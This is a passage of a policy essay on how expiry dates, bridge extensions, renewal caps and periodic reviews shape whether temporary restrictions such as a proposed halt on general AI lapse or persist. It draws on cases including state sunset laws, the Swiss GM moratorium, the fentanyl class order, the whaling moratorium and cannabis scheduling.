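If a halt continues by mistake, Congress can repeal it the following year, although the treatments and growth lost in the meantime may be considerable. If Barnett is right, Congress may be unable to correct a mistaken lapse.

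One reply is that if no indicator can show that a point of no return is near, the same caution would justify keeping the halt in its thirtieth year as much as in its first. This is a serious objection to a halt with no end date, but it supports requiring a decision on whether to continue it more than it supports letting the halt lapse without one. Another reply is that the deaths Bostrom counts during a delay cannot be undone either.

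The most practical reply is that a permanent halt might never pass. In Coate and Morris's model, voters reject useful temporary measures because they expect them to last, and an expiry date could win over some such voters. The choice may be between an expiring halt and no halt, and even a halt that risks lapsing too soon would give researchers some time.

### Bridges, staggered dates and limits on renewal

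A short extension can keep a law from lapsing by accident. At the end of 2005, Congress briefly extended the expiring PATRIOT Act powers, then renewed most of them in March 2006. That extension required a vote, which a deadlocked Congress might not manage, but a law can include an automatic extension from the start. The US bankruptcy law of 1800 was to last five years and then until the end of the next session of Congress, though Congress repealed it early. An AI halt could similarly continue for a single extra 90 days if Congress had not voted by the deadline. Letting one chamber trigger the extension would be legally risky, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber cannot change people's legal rights by its own vote.

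A bridge only helps if legislators use the time. One way to make them vote is to send proposals to the floor automatically, as a bill that Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in 1979 would have done. Each year the president would have sent Congress recommendations on a different group of agencies, and if the committees did not act within a year, the proposals would have gone to the floor of each chamber. Congress never passed a general law of this kind. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) describes procedures that can also remove the threat of a filibuster, which lets 41 senators block a bill. With such a procedure, a simple majority of the Senate could renew an AI halt. But Congress makes its own rules and can set them aside, so even a guaranteed vote depends on its leaders scheduling it.

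Staggered expiry gives different parts of a restriction different end dates. Limits on moderately capable systems could end after two years and limits on the most capable after six, so that restricted development would not all start at once. Rules for tracking chips could outlast both. Barnett argues that tracking costs relatively little today and preserves the option of a later halt, so legislators who opposed a long halt might still accept it. Tracking would also let a government that had lifted a halt reimpose it more quickly. The drawback of staggering is that companies could use the systems released first to improve their methods for the ones still restricted.

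A cap on the number of renewals guards against routine renewal, which extends a rule without reassessing its merits. A two-year halt that Congress could renew twice would last at most six years. If the House, the Senate and the president each independently favoured renewal 90% of the time, the halt would reach that limit about 53% of the time. The cap could not bind a later Congress, which could always pass a new halt, but supporters would have to write and defend a new law instead of changing one date in the old one. If the danger remained after six years, they would have to do this by a deadline that developers had known about from the start.

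## What happened when expiry dates arrived

When an expiry date arrives, legislators can let the rule lapse, or reassess it and then decide. They can also just change the date, which is routine renewal. Outsiders cannot see how carefully legislators thought about a rule, but four signs suggest that they did not think about it much:

- They had no new evidence, such as a study finished since the last vote.
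- They debated the extension briefly or not at all.
- They put it in an unrelated bill, often one that had to pass.
- They extended the rule repeatedly for short periods.

Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A committee may have studied the evidence before a short debate, or may want three more months to finish its work. The case is much clearer when a rule shows all four signs several times in a row.

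### Sunset laws for state agencies

The largest body of evidence concerns agencies rather than restrictions. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. Such laws close an agency or licensing board on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it. By 1982, 36 states had adopted one, according to Kearney's *Sunset* (1990), which reports a survey of those states.

Common Cause, the campaign group that drafted a model sunset law, counted 271 bodies closed under sunset laws by 1982. Kearney counted about 325 by January 1989, according to Daniels (1994), *Termination, Innovation and the American States*. If the two counts are comparable, only about 54 bodies closed between 1982 and 1989, probably because legislatures had closed the easiest targets first. Florida closed 90 agencies and created 104 new ones.

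By then 12 of the 36 states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Most of the 12 had part-time legislators with few staff, who struggled to carry out the reviews. South Carolina dropped its programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they saved, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

Kearney's total does not show how many reviews ended in closure. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, supply that figure for 11 states, using results from 2005 to 2014:

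| State | Reviews | Ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Nine other states | 152 | 11 | 7% |
| All 11 states | 505 | 104 | 21% |

Ohio reviews many small boards and temporary committees, which are easy to close. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware closed nothing in 48 reviews. The sample is uneven, since Delaware's figures cover one year and Washington's cover eight. Some of the boards that closed might also have done so without a review.

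A high renewal rate does not mean the renewals were routine. Baugus and Bose also looked at 15 reviews, a sample they call nonscientific. Legislators renewed five of the boards or laws without significant changes and seven with changes, abolished two and postponed one decision. Baugus and Bose conclude that sunset laws work mainly as a bargaining tool, because an agency that could close has to listen to legislators. Texas once let its dental board lapse after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted.

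Texas has the best-known programme. Its legislature has put 134 bodies under review, normally every 12 years, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). Commission staff publish a report on each body, and the members hold a public hearing before advising the legislature. In *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the commission counts 603 reviews since 1977. After 42 of them (7%) the state abolished the body outright, and after another 54 (9%) it moved or merged the body's work. These are the commission's own figures, and it has an interest in appearing useful.

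Abolishing an agency can change little. In 2025 Texas ended its Lottery Commission by not passing the bill to continue it, but another agency now runs the lottery. When a similar bill for the state transport department failed in 2009, legislators held a special session to save the department, according to the Texas Comptroller.

Idaho comes closer to routine renewal. Its agencies' rules expire every year, and a study quoted by the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, found that legislators extend them "more or less automatically". In 2019 the two chambers disagreed and adjourned without renewing any of them. The governor then reissued most of the rules and let some expire.

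Studies of whether sunset laws reduce regulation give a mixed answer. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* (Sobel and Dove, 2016) compared all fifty states and found sunset provisions the most effective of the review methods it examined. A newer study by Jones and Quandt covers 1963 to 2022, according to the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*. Quandt, who works for the Cicero Institute, which advises states on policy, writes in a summary, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, that expiry dates help only if legislators really review the rules and there is a credible prospect that the rules will lapse by default. Otherwise, Quandt writes, they become "symbolic deadlines". States choose whether to adopt sunset laws, so in all such comparisons the adopters may have differed from the other states to begin with.

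These figures are only a rough guide to a ban on general AI. A licensing board has members and licence holders who want it to continue and hardly anyone with a strong reason to oppose it, whereas such a ban would have rich opponents from its first day.

### The Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops

In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified (GM) crops. Parliament has extended it several times, most recently to the end of 2030, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. Scientists may still run field trials, and the moratorium does not cover the sale of GM food.

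The Swiss government asked to extend its GMO moratorium for the first time, by three years, so that a national research programme on the risks and benefits of GM plants could finish "without political pressure", according to the Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium "For GMO-free agriculture"*. The extension gave researchers time to produce missing evidence, so it was not a routine renewal.

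The programme's August 2012 report found no evidence that GM crops posed a greater risk to health or the environment than conventional ones, though it projected only modest gains for Swiss farmers. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, in its debates on agricultural policy for 2014 to 2017. By 2015 the government was giving a different reason for a further extension. It wanted time to work out how GM and conventional farms could coexist and how consumers could choose between their products, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*.

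In 2021 the Swiss lower house voted 144 to 27 to extend the GMO moratorium for another four years, and the extension explicitly covered gene-edited plants, according to the campaign site GMWatch's *Switzerland extends its GMO moratorium* (2021). The latest extension had a different cause, the government's delay in producing a draft law on new breeding methods that parliament had requested by mid-2024, as Swissinfo reported. Ministers feared a legal vacuum if the moratorium ended before the law was ready. A committee proposed two more years, the government argued for five, and the lower house agreed to five by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*.

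Each extension had a stated justification, but it changed after research weakened the original one. The government also prolonged the moratorium by missing parliament's deadline for the draft law. Slow rule-writing could prolong the Sanders and Casar pause on advanced AI in the same way.

However, 79% of the Swiss supported extending the moratorium in a poll reported in VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering*. VLOG represents the GM-free food industry, but the poll came from a platform funded by Syngenta and Bayer, which sell GM seeds and had no reason to want that result. The moratorium is probably not entrenched by Levinson and Sachs's test of whether a majority would adopt a rule again.

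### Fentanyl-related substances

Illegal manufacturers can slightly alter fentanyl, a powerful opioid, to make a new drug that the law does not yet list. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) responded by banning a whole class of related substances, defined by chemical structure, under Schedule I, the strictest category of drug control. The order could last two years, but Congress extended it ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025).

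The ten extensions ran from February 2020 to September 2025, averaging less than seven months each. Filter's *Why Would the Temporary Class-Wide Fentanyl Bans Ever Expire?*, a critical article, counts seven of them in 2021 and 2022. One moved the deadline by about three weeks, from late January to 18 February 2022, in a stopgap spending bill discussed at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021). Two longer extensions, in December 2022 and March 2025, were also in spending laws.

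When Congress first extended the class order, it required a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. The study, *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), had few cases to draw on, as courts sentenced two people for trafficking substances covered only by the class order in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020. Supporters could take the low numbers as a sign that the order deterred manufacturers, and opponents as a sign that it was unnecessary. Deaths involving fentanyl rose while the order was in force, but most involved fentanyl itself, which was already illegal to sell on the street.

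The agencies could not easily have reassessed the class one substance at a time. It contains thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The DEA did examine seven individually. It received the health department's evaluation in October 2024 and issued its decision in September 2025 (*Schedules of Controlled Substances*, 2025). At seven every 11 months, a thousand would take about 130 years, although the agencies could presumably examine many at once. A cap on AI training computation would raise a similar problem, because it would also forbid a large class of systems that nobody had tested.

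More than 100 civil rights groups objected that the class order would expose more people to mandatory prison sentences, including for substances that might be harmless. In 2021 the federal agencies proposed a permanent ban with a quicker way to remove any substance that proved less dangerous. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act*, which became law on 16 July 2025, made the class ban permanent without that quicker route. It passed the Senate 84 to 16 and the House 321 to 104. After all the extensions, the effects of the individual drugs were still unsettled, and the permanent law sets no date for Congress to return to the question.

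### The Dickey-Wicker rider on embryo research

Since 1996, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a rider to the annual US health spending law, has barred the use of federal money to create human embryos for research or to fund research that destroys them. Congress has renewed it about 30 times, with hardly any change to its wording.

Science changed much more. In 1998 privately funded researchers first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of tissue, by destroying embryos. The rider did not address whether the government could fund later work on the cells. In 1999 the health department's lawyers decided that it could. A federal judge disagreed in 2010 and briefly halted the funding, and an appeals court overruled him in 2011. Congress could have settled the dispute in any of its annual renewals of the rider but left it to lawyers and judges.

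The rider is the clearest example here of routine renewal. Congress attaches it to a bill that funds the whole health department, so a legislator who wanted to block it would have to hold up that bill. Yet many of its supporters believe that destroying an embryo is wrong whatever the medical benefit, and no new study would change their minds. Some supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence may likewise believe that building it is wrong whatever the benefit, in which case a review of the evidence would do little to change their votes.

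### The assault weapons ban

In September 1994 the United States began a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic rifles with military features and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. People could keep and resell the ones already in circulation. The ban expired on 13 September 2004.

Congress had required a study of the assault weapons ban's effects. In 2004 the criminologist Christopher Koper and his colleagues reported that criminals had used assault weapons in about 2% to 8% of gun crimes before the ban, and that renewing it would probably have a small effect on gun violence, perhaps too small to measure. They warned that it was still early to judge its effects, because millions of older large magazines remained on sale. An AI halt that left existing models in use could be equally hard to evaluate.

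The study does not seem to have decided the outcome. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal of the assault weapons ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. President Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders never held a vote on one.

The House had also voted to repeal the ban in 1996, by 239 to 173, but the Senate did not take up the repeal, so the ban survived. Eight years later the House still opposed the ban and could end it by doing nothing, a real example of the effect of defaults described earlier. Supporters have not managed to restore it. A new ban failed in the Senate in 2013, and another passed the House in 2022 but went no further.

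### Three expiry dates for AI

From January 2020, California's AB 1215 banned police from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance with body cameras. Legislators shortened the ban to three years before passing the bill. In 2022 a bill to make the ban permanent failed in the state Senate, and the ban lapsed on 1 January 2023. Attempts to bring it back in 2023 and 2024 also failed.

AB 1215 required no review, and a review would have had little to examine. Axon, the main American maker of police body cameras, had decided in 2019 not to add face recognition to them, so the ban covered something that few police forces could buy. Its lapse probably changed little at first. In December 2025 Axon began testing the technology with police in Edmonton, Canada. By then, California no longer had a specific ban that would stop a similar trial.

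In December 2021 Italy's parliament suspended the use of face-recognition cameras in public places until it passed a law on the subject, or until the end of 2023 at the latest. Police could still use them to fight crime if the data protection authority approved. No such law had passed by 2023, when the government moved the deadline to 31 December 2025 in a decree that dealt mostly with other matters. It is unclear whether the moratorium continued after that. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except in a few serious situations.

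Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 mainly requires companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. It also set up a state AI office that reports to legislators every year. The act was originally due to be repealed on 1 May 2025, but in its 2025 session the legislature moved the date to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure rules. This suggests that legislators did reassess the law, although it had been in force for less than a year. The 2027 legislative session will be the last regular one before the new date.

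### Why some rules lapsed and others did not

| Rule | First end date | Extensions | Review held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss GM crop moratorium | November 2010 | 5 | Yes, a national research programme | In force until the end of 2030 |
| Fentanyl class order | February 2020 | 10 | Yes, a GAO study | Permanent since July 2025 |
| Dickey-Wicker rider | September 1996 | About 30 | None required | Renewed with each year's funding |
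| Assault weapons ban | September 2004 | 0 | Yes, government-funded studies | Lapsed |
| California AB 1215 | January 2023 | 0 | None required | Lapsed |
| Italian face-recognition moratorium | December 2023 | At least 1 | None required | Status after December 2025 unclear |
| Utah AI Policy Act | May 2025 | 1 | Annual reports by the state AI office | Due for repeal in July 2027 |

Holding a review does not explain which rules survived their expiry dates. Legislators had studies in the Swiss, fentanyl and assault weapons cases, but they kept the first two rules and the third expired. The findings did not determine the results either, since the Swiss study weakened the main argument for a rule that parliament then kept.

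The people each rule restricted seem to have mattered more. The assault weapons ban and AB 1215 restricted gun owners and police forces, who are well organised and have strong allies in legislatures. The rules that lasted often left their most powerful potential opponents a legal way to proceed. Swiss scientists could run field trials, American researchers could study embryos with private money, and Italian police could seek approval for their cameras. The fentanyl order mainly affected people accused of drug crimes, who have little influence. *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) similarly suggests that state agencies with more influence and public support can easily resist change.

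On this evidence, a halt on general AI would be more likely to lapse than to become permanent, because it would restrict some of the richest companies in the world. Exempting tool AI would reduce opposition, but companies whose main business is general models would still oppose the halt.

The choice of bill also mattered. Congress kept the fentanyl order and the Dickey-Wicker rider in force through spending laws it had to pass. Supporters of AB 1215 needed a separate bill to extend it, and the assault weapons renewal was attached to a bill whose own sponsors were willing to abandon it. Supporters of an AI halt that needed yearly renewal would therefore probably want it in a spending law, where it would be most likely to survive and least likely to get a serious debate.

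Both explanations come from looking at the outcomes first and then searching for differences, and seven cases could support several other explanations. The cases are also not a random sample. People write about the fentanyl order because Congress extended it ten times and about the assault weapons ban because its end was controversial, but few write about minor restrictions that end quietly on time.

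Suppose a legislature passes 100 temporary restrictions, lets 80 lapse and renews 20. If writers notice half of the renewals but only one in 40 of the lapses, the known cases will be 10 renewals and 2 lapses. A reader would conclude that 83% are renewed, when the true figure is 20%. To get an unbiased estimate, researchers would have to list every temporary restriction a legislature passed over a decade and follow each one to its end. Baugus and Bose's figures come closest to this, but they count reviews of state boards and laws in general rather than temporary restrictions, and cover only some states and years.

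## Periodic review: what gives a review force

Periodic review means reassessing a rule on a schedule, for example every four years, without waiting for someone to ask. This gives a restriction's critics a regular hearing, but legislators can still keep it after a study has weakened the case for it, as the Swiss did with genetically modified crops. A review's effect depends partly on how independent the reviewers are and partly on its force, meaning what the law requires anyone to do about their findings.

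### Independence and force

Reviewers are independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in the answer appoints them, pays them or writes their questions. The questions matter because a minister who asks only about danger will get one-sided findings even from honest experts, as will an agency that tests only for danger.

Independent reviewers may have no power, while a ministry's own staff may decide a rule's future. If reviewers are not independent, giving their reviews more force gives the decision to whoever controls them.

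A review has least force when it is only advisory. Australia's 2002 law on embryo research, for example, required a report to Parliament but did not require the government to respond to it.

A review has slightly more force when the government must respond to it in public. The UK's Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament every year on progress in cutting emissions, and under the Climate Change Act 2008 ministers must answer the points it raises. They can reject the advice or reply vaguely, but opponents can quote the reply back to them.

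A finding can also change what happens if the legislature doesn't act. Members of the US Congress used to block the closure of military bases in their districts. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of bases to close, and the president had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against all of them within 45 days. Congress never did, and the House rejected such a resolution by 324 votes to 85 in 2005. In the earlier model of votes on an AI halt, a finding that changed the default in this way would raise the chance of the halt ending from one in eight to seven in eight.

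The strongest reviews are binding. Independent commissions redraw the UK's parliamentary constituencies every eight years. Parliament once had to approve the new maps, and the government never put the 2018 proposals to a vote. A 2020 Act removed that step, so ministers must now bring the maps into force unchanged. The next set took effect before the 2024 election. The commissions must keep almost every constituency's electorate within 5% of the average. Reviewers of an AI halt would have no such numerical rule, so a binding review would give them far more discretion than the commissions have.

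### The Lockhart Review

Australia's Parliament passed two laws in December 2002. One banned human cloning, including therapeutic cloning, in which scientists put the nucleus of an ordinary body cell into an egg and take stem cells from the resulting embryo. The other let scientists use, under licence, surplus embryos from fertility treatment.

The embryo-research law contained both an expiry date and a review clause. Scientists could at first destroy only embryos that clinics had created before 5 April 2002, but that limit ended automatically on 5 April 2005 (Australian Government, 2002). Parliament required an independent review of the rest of the law and of the cloning ban, with a report due by 19 December 2005. Unlike the date limit, the ban on therapeutic cloning would continue until Parliament voted to change it.

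In June 2005 the minister for ageing, Julie Bishop, appointed six reviewers with the agreement of every state and territory, as the law required. John Lockhart, a retired federal judge, chaired the committee, which also included a neurologist, a neuroscientist, a stomach specialist, a clinical ethicist, and a lawyer who also worked on ethics. The health department paid a private firm to run the committee's office. The law set the main questions, on advances in research, their possible medical uses and community standards, and the minister added others, such as the effects on the economy.

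The Legislation Review Committee (2005) reported on the last permitted day, with 54 unanimous recommendations. It recommended keeping the ban on cloning to produce a baby but allowing therapeutic cloning under licence, if nobody implanted the embryos or let them develop for more than 14 days. It reasoned that the greater an activity's potential benefit, the stronger and more widely shared the ethical objections must be to justify a ban. Australians already accepted that fertility clinics created embryos and discarded some of them, so the committee thought it inconsistent to forbid this for research into other diseases.

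The committee also found that the law had stopped research on maturing eggs in the laboratory, a technique that could spare women some hormone treatment. Parliament had apparently not intended this. It happened because the law counted a fertilised egg as an embryo from a very early stage, so the committee proposed a slightly later starting point, the first cell division.

Cabinet rejected the recommendation on therapeutic cloning in June 2006, according to JURIST's *Australia PM allows parliamentary free vote on stem cell cloning ban* (2006). Prime Minister John Howard also commissioned a consulting firm to report on whether scientific advances justified changing the law. The consultants found no significant change since 2002. The bioethics news site BioEdge reported that the government received the report in June but published it later, and suspected an attempt to catch the reform's supporters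 off guard. The consultants considered a narrower question than Lockhart's committee, which based its case on ethics and public opinion as well as new science.

Senator Natasha Stott Despoja, who opposed the ban, did not wait for the government and announced in March that she would sponsor a bill to carry out the committee's scientific recommendations. *Additional comments* (Stott Despoja and Webber, 2006) says the two senators wanted to open up a debate that cabinet had settled in private. In early August Howard said that cabinet clearly favoured the status quo. Little more than a week later, facing a revolt by his backbenchers, he allowed a free vote, in which members follow their own beliefs instead of the party's instructions, according to *Conscience Votes in the Federal Parliament since 1996* (McKeown, Lundie and Woods, 2008). Kay Patterson, a former health minister from Howard's party,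 then introduced her own bill.

The bill passed the Senate by 34 votes to 32, as a member of the Australian Capital Territory's legislature recalled in ACT Hansard (2008). A tied vote fails in the Senate, so the bill would have failed if one supporter had voted against it. On 6 December the House of Representatives voted 82 to 62 in favour, according to its *Votes and Proceedings* (2006). Howard, his health minister and the leader of the opposition voted against it, while Bishop, who had appointed the reviewers, voted for it.

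### Why the report changed the law

The legal deadline prevented the government from putting off the review indefinitely or leaving it unfinished. The report also went to both houses of Parliament and to the heads of the state governments, so cabinet could reject it but could not stop other politicians from taking it up. The law required the committee to recommend any amendments it thought necessary, which gave the senators specific proposals to put into a bill. A licensing body for embryo research already existed, so Parliament could allow therapeutic cloning by extending a system that worked.

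None of this would have been enough without the free vote, which was not part of the review's design. The bill would almost certainly have failed if Howard had ordered his party to vote against it. The review made it harder for cabinet to do nothing, but the decision still depended on politics. Parliament might also have relaxed the ban eventually without a review, because Britain had allowed therapeutic cloning since 2001 and Australian scientists were campaigning for the same freedom.

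Critics attacked the committee's membership. The speaker in ACT Hansard complained that it had no religious minister and nobody to represent the general community, although the committee described its stomach specialist, Barry Marshall, as also a community advocate. The second review, which the 2006 amendments required, had five members, including a Catholic priest. According to the Legislation Review Committee's *Report of the Independent Review* (2011), they could not agree on therapeutic cloning, but the committee still recommended allowing it to continue. By then scientists could make similar stem cells from adult tissue, and therapeutic cloning had not lived up to its early promise. One of the five, Loane Skene, had sat on Lockhart's committee and become its spokesperson after he died, so she was partly reviewing her own advice.

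### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. They promised a comprehensive scientific assessment by 1990, after which they would consider setting other limits.

The Commission's scientists assessed several whale populations and designed a procedure for setting safe catches. The procedure calculates a limit from past catches and estimates of current numbers, reduces the limit when the estimates are uncertain, and allows no catch from a population below 54% of its pre-whaling size. The scientists tested it by simulating a century of whaling with unreliable data. In 1993 the Commission declined to adopt the procedure, which its scientific committee had unanimously recommended, and the committee's chairman, Philip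 Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but refused to use it until members agreed on a system of inspection. Talks on inspection broke down in 2006, and the moratorium remains in force.

A common explanation is that many members objected to killing whales at all, rather than to killing too many. Australia had opposed commercial whaling in principle since 1979, and that objection did not depend on estimates of whale numbers. In 2018 members voted 40 to 27 for a declaration that the moratorium should stay.

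Some of the caution had a factual basis. In the 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had secretly caught roughly 180,000 more whales than they had reported, so it was reasonable to insist on inspectors. An estimate of about 760,000 minke whales in Antarctic waters, which whaling countries often quoted, also turned out to be too high for later years. Both explanations may be right, since members voted the same way for different reasons.

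The moratorium was hard to lift even when opinion shifted, because changing catch limits takes three quarters of the votes cast. In 2006 a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary passed by 33 votes to 32, but lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. By one of Levinson and Sachs's comparisons, the moratorium was entrenched that year, because a majority wanted to end it and could not, but by their other comparison it was not, because adopting it had also taken three quarters of the votes.

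Norway and Japan avoided the whaling moratorium in other ways. Norway had formally objected in 1982, which exempted it, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

The whaling review had a deadline and competent scientists, but the members had promised only to "consider" new limits, and the review did not address some of their main reasons for the moratorium. A review of an AI halt could have the same gap if the halt's sponsors justified it by the risk of losing control but many of its supporters mainly wanted to protect jobs.

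### The Montreal Protocol's panels

The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, gives its reviews more force. From 1990, members had to reassess their controls at least every four years and convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. One panel now covers the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third the cost and availability of substitutes. Industry employees on the third panel weaken its independence, but they know which substitutes work.

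The panels only advise, but their advice has weight because the adjustment procedure lets members change the schedule for any chemical already in the treaty. Members try to reach consensus, and if they can't, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most developing members and most developed ones. An adjustment binds every member, including any that opposed it, six months after formal notice, and national parliaments don't have to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

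After the first panels reported, members agreed in 1990 that developed countries would stop using the main CFCs by 2000, instead of halving their use as first planned, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. In 2007 they agreed to phase out HCFCs, which were temporary substitutes for CFCs, ten years earlier than planned.

These reviews mostly tightened the rules because scientists found more ozone loss than they had expected and substitutes proved cheaper than industry had feared. But members could use the same procedure to loosen a rule, and in 2018 they allowed small amounts of HCFCs for uses such as servicing fire-suppression equipment. They also granted temporary exemptions, such as one for CFCs in asthma inhalers.

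A cap on the computation used to train AI might follow a similar course. A fixed cap allows more capable AI as training methods improve, so reviewers who only wanted to hold capability steady would have to lower it at every review. Even entirely fair reviewers could therefore disappoint people who expect regular reviews to loosen a halt.

### Face recognition in New York schools

In January 2020 the school district of Lockport, New York, switched on a face-recognition system that had cost about $1.4 million. That December the state barred all schools from buying or using biometric technology, which identifies people by physical features such as faces or fingerprints. The ban was to last until July 2022 or until the state's education commissioner authorised the technology, whichever came later. The state's technology office had to study the subject before the commissioner could authorise it.

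No report had appeared by July 2022, but the pause continued because of the words "whichever came later". The office published its study in August 2023 and concluded that the risks of face recognition in schools might outweigh its benefits. The software made more mistakes with children, women and people of colour. It also seemed unlikely to prevent many shootings, since about 70% of school shooters between 1980 and 2019 were current students, whom a system built to spot banned outsiders would not flag.

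In September 2023 the commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned face recognition in schools. She let school districts decide whether to use other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers, so the review tightened one part of the pause and lifted another. Her department had let Lockport's system go ahead in 2019, which makes it hard to argue that the outcome was settled from the start.

The New York law gave the study more force than the Australian law gave the Lockhart review, because an official had to make a decision before any school could use the technology. But the New York law required only one study, so nobody has to review face recognition in schools again, however accurate the software becomes.

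## Cannabis in Schedule I: fifty years of scientific review

New York studied face recognition in schools once before reaching a decision, whereas the US government has reviewed its ban on cannabis repeatedly since 1970 and kept the plant in Schedule I until April 2026. For most of that time, the DEA both enforced the ban and judged the case for relaxing it.

### What puts a drug in Schedule I

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, with the tightest controls in Schedule I. The Act gives three criteria for that schedule:

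- a high potential for abuse
- no currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States
- a lack of accepted safety for use under medical supervision

Nobody may produce, supply or possess a Schedule I drug outside federally approved research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). Congress can change a drug's scheduling by law, as it did with fentanyl-related substances. Otherwise the decision belongs to the attorney general, who normally delegates it to the DEA.

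Anyone can petition the DEA to change a drug's schedule. Before starting that process, the agency must obtain a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department and give its findings great weight. If the change is contested, an administrative law judge at the DEA hears evidence and recommends an outcome. The head of the DEA can reject the recommendation, and the losing side can then go to a federal appeals court.

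Most of the argument over cannabis has been about the second criterion, whether the drug has an accepted medical use. The lower schedules are all for drugs that have one, so the DEA reads the law as keeping any controlled drug without one in Schedule I. Under that reading, evidence that cannabis was less dangerous than heroin, another Schedule I drug, was not enough by itself to move it to a lower schedule.

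### A provisional placement

Congress put cannabis in Schedule I in 1970. Roger Egeberg, the senior health official who advised it, had recommended keeping the drug there at least until researchers finished studies then under way. The same law created a commission to study cannabis, and President Nixon appointed nine of its 13 members, including the chairman, Raymond Shafer, a former governor of Pennsylvania.

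In its March 1972 report, the Shafer Commission recommended that possessing cannabis for personal use should no longer be a crime, but that selling it for profit should remain one. Nixon had already said he would not support legalisation whatever the commission recommended, and Congress did not act on the report.

The commission concentrated on how to treat users, so its report did not settle whether cannabis had a medical use. Even if it had, the Act did not require Congress or the attorney general to respond, and the placement had no expiry date. Cannabis therefore stayed in Schedule I by default after the study meant to inform the decision had ended.

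### The petitions

In May 1972 the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) and two other organisations petitioned to loosen the controls on cannabis. The DEA's predecessor refused to consider the petition, saying that a 1961 treaty, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, required strict control. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent the case back in 1974, 1977 and 1980. In 1977 it held that the agency had to consult the health department when more than one schedule would satisfy the treaty.

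A full hearing began in 1986. In September 1988 the DEA's judge, Francis Young, recommended moving cannabis to Schedule II, which allows medical use under tight controls. He found that doctors accepted it for nausea caused by chemotherapy and for muscle spasms in diseases such as multiple sclerosis. He considered acceptance by a respectable minority of doctors to be enough, a standard he took from malpractice law.

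The DEA's administrator, John Lawn, rejected the recommendation in December 1989 because he thought it rested on anecdotes from patients and doctors rather than on sound studies. In 1991 the appeals court sent the case back again, because Lawn's test for accepted medical use seemed to include conditions that no Schedule I drug could meet, such as general availability. His successor, Robert Bonner, dropped those conditions in 1992 and refused the petition under a five-part test:

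1. Chemists know the drug's composition and can reproduce it.
2. There are adequate safety studies.
3. Adequate, well-controlled studies prove that it works.
4. Qualified experts accept it.
5. The scientific evidence is widely available.

The court upheld this decision in 1994. The DEA applied the same test to the petitions that followed.

| Petition | Filed by | Final refusal | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
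| 1972 | NORML and two other organisations | 1992 | 20 years |
| 1995 | Jon Gettman, a former director of NORML, and the publisher of *High Times* | 2001 | 6 years |
| 2002 | A coalition of patients' and reform groups | 2011 | 9 years |
| 2009 | Bryan Krumm, a nurse practitioner | 2016 | 7 years |
| 2011 | The governors of Washington and Rhode Island | 2016 | 5 years |

The health department advised keeping cannabis in Schedule I before each of the refusals of 2001, 2011 and 2016. The DEA received the department's evaluation for the 2002 petition in December 2006 but did not refuse the petition until mid-2011, weeks after the petitioners had asked a court to order a decision. The Act sets no deadline for deciding a petition.

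### The circular problem

To show an accepted medical use under the five-part test, supporters of cannabis needed large trials of the kind drug companies run, but Schedule I made those trials difficult. Researchers needed a special DEA registration and secure storage. From 1999 to 2015, privately funded cannabis studies also had to pass a Public Health Service review that was not required for any other Schedule I drug.

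From 1968 until 2021, the only legal source of cannabis for American researchers was a farm at the University of Mississippi under contract to the government. The farm grew cannabis for research rather than for sale. A company generally has to test the same product it will later market, so it could not use the farm's supply to develop a commercial medicine. Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied in 2001 to grow a second supply. A DEA judge recommended approval in 2007, but the agency refused in 2009. The agency announced in 2016 that it would license more growers, and did not start doing so until 2021.

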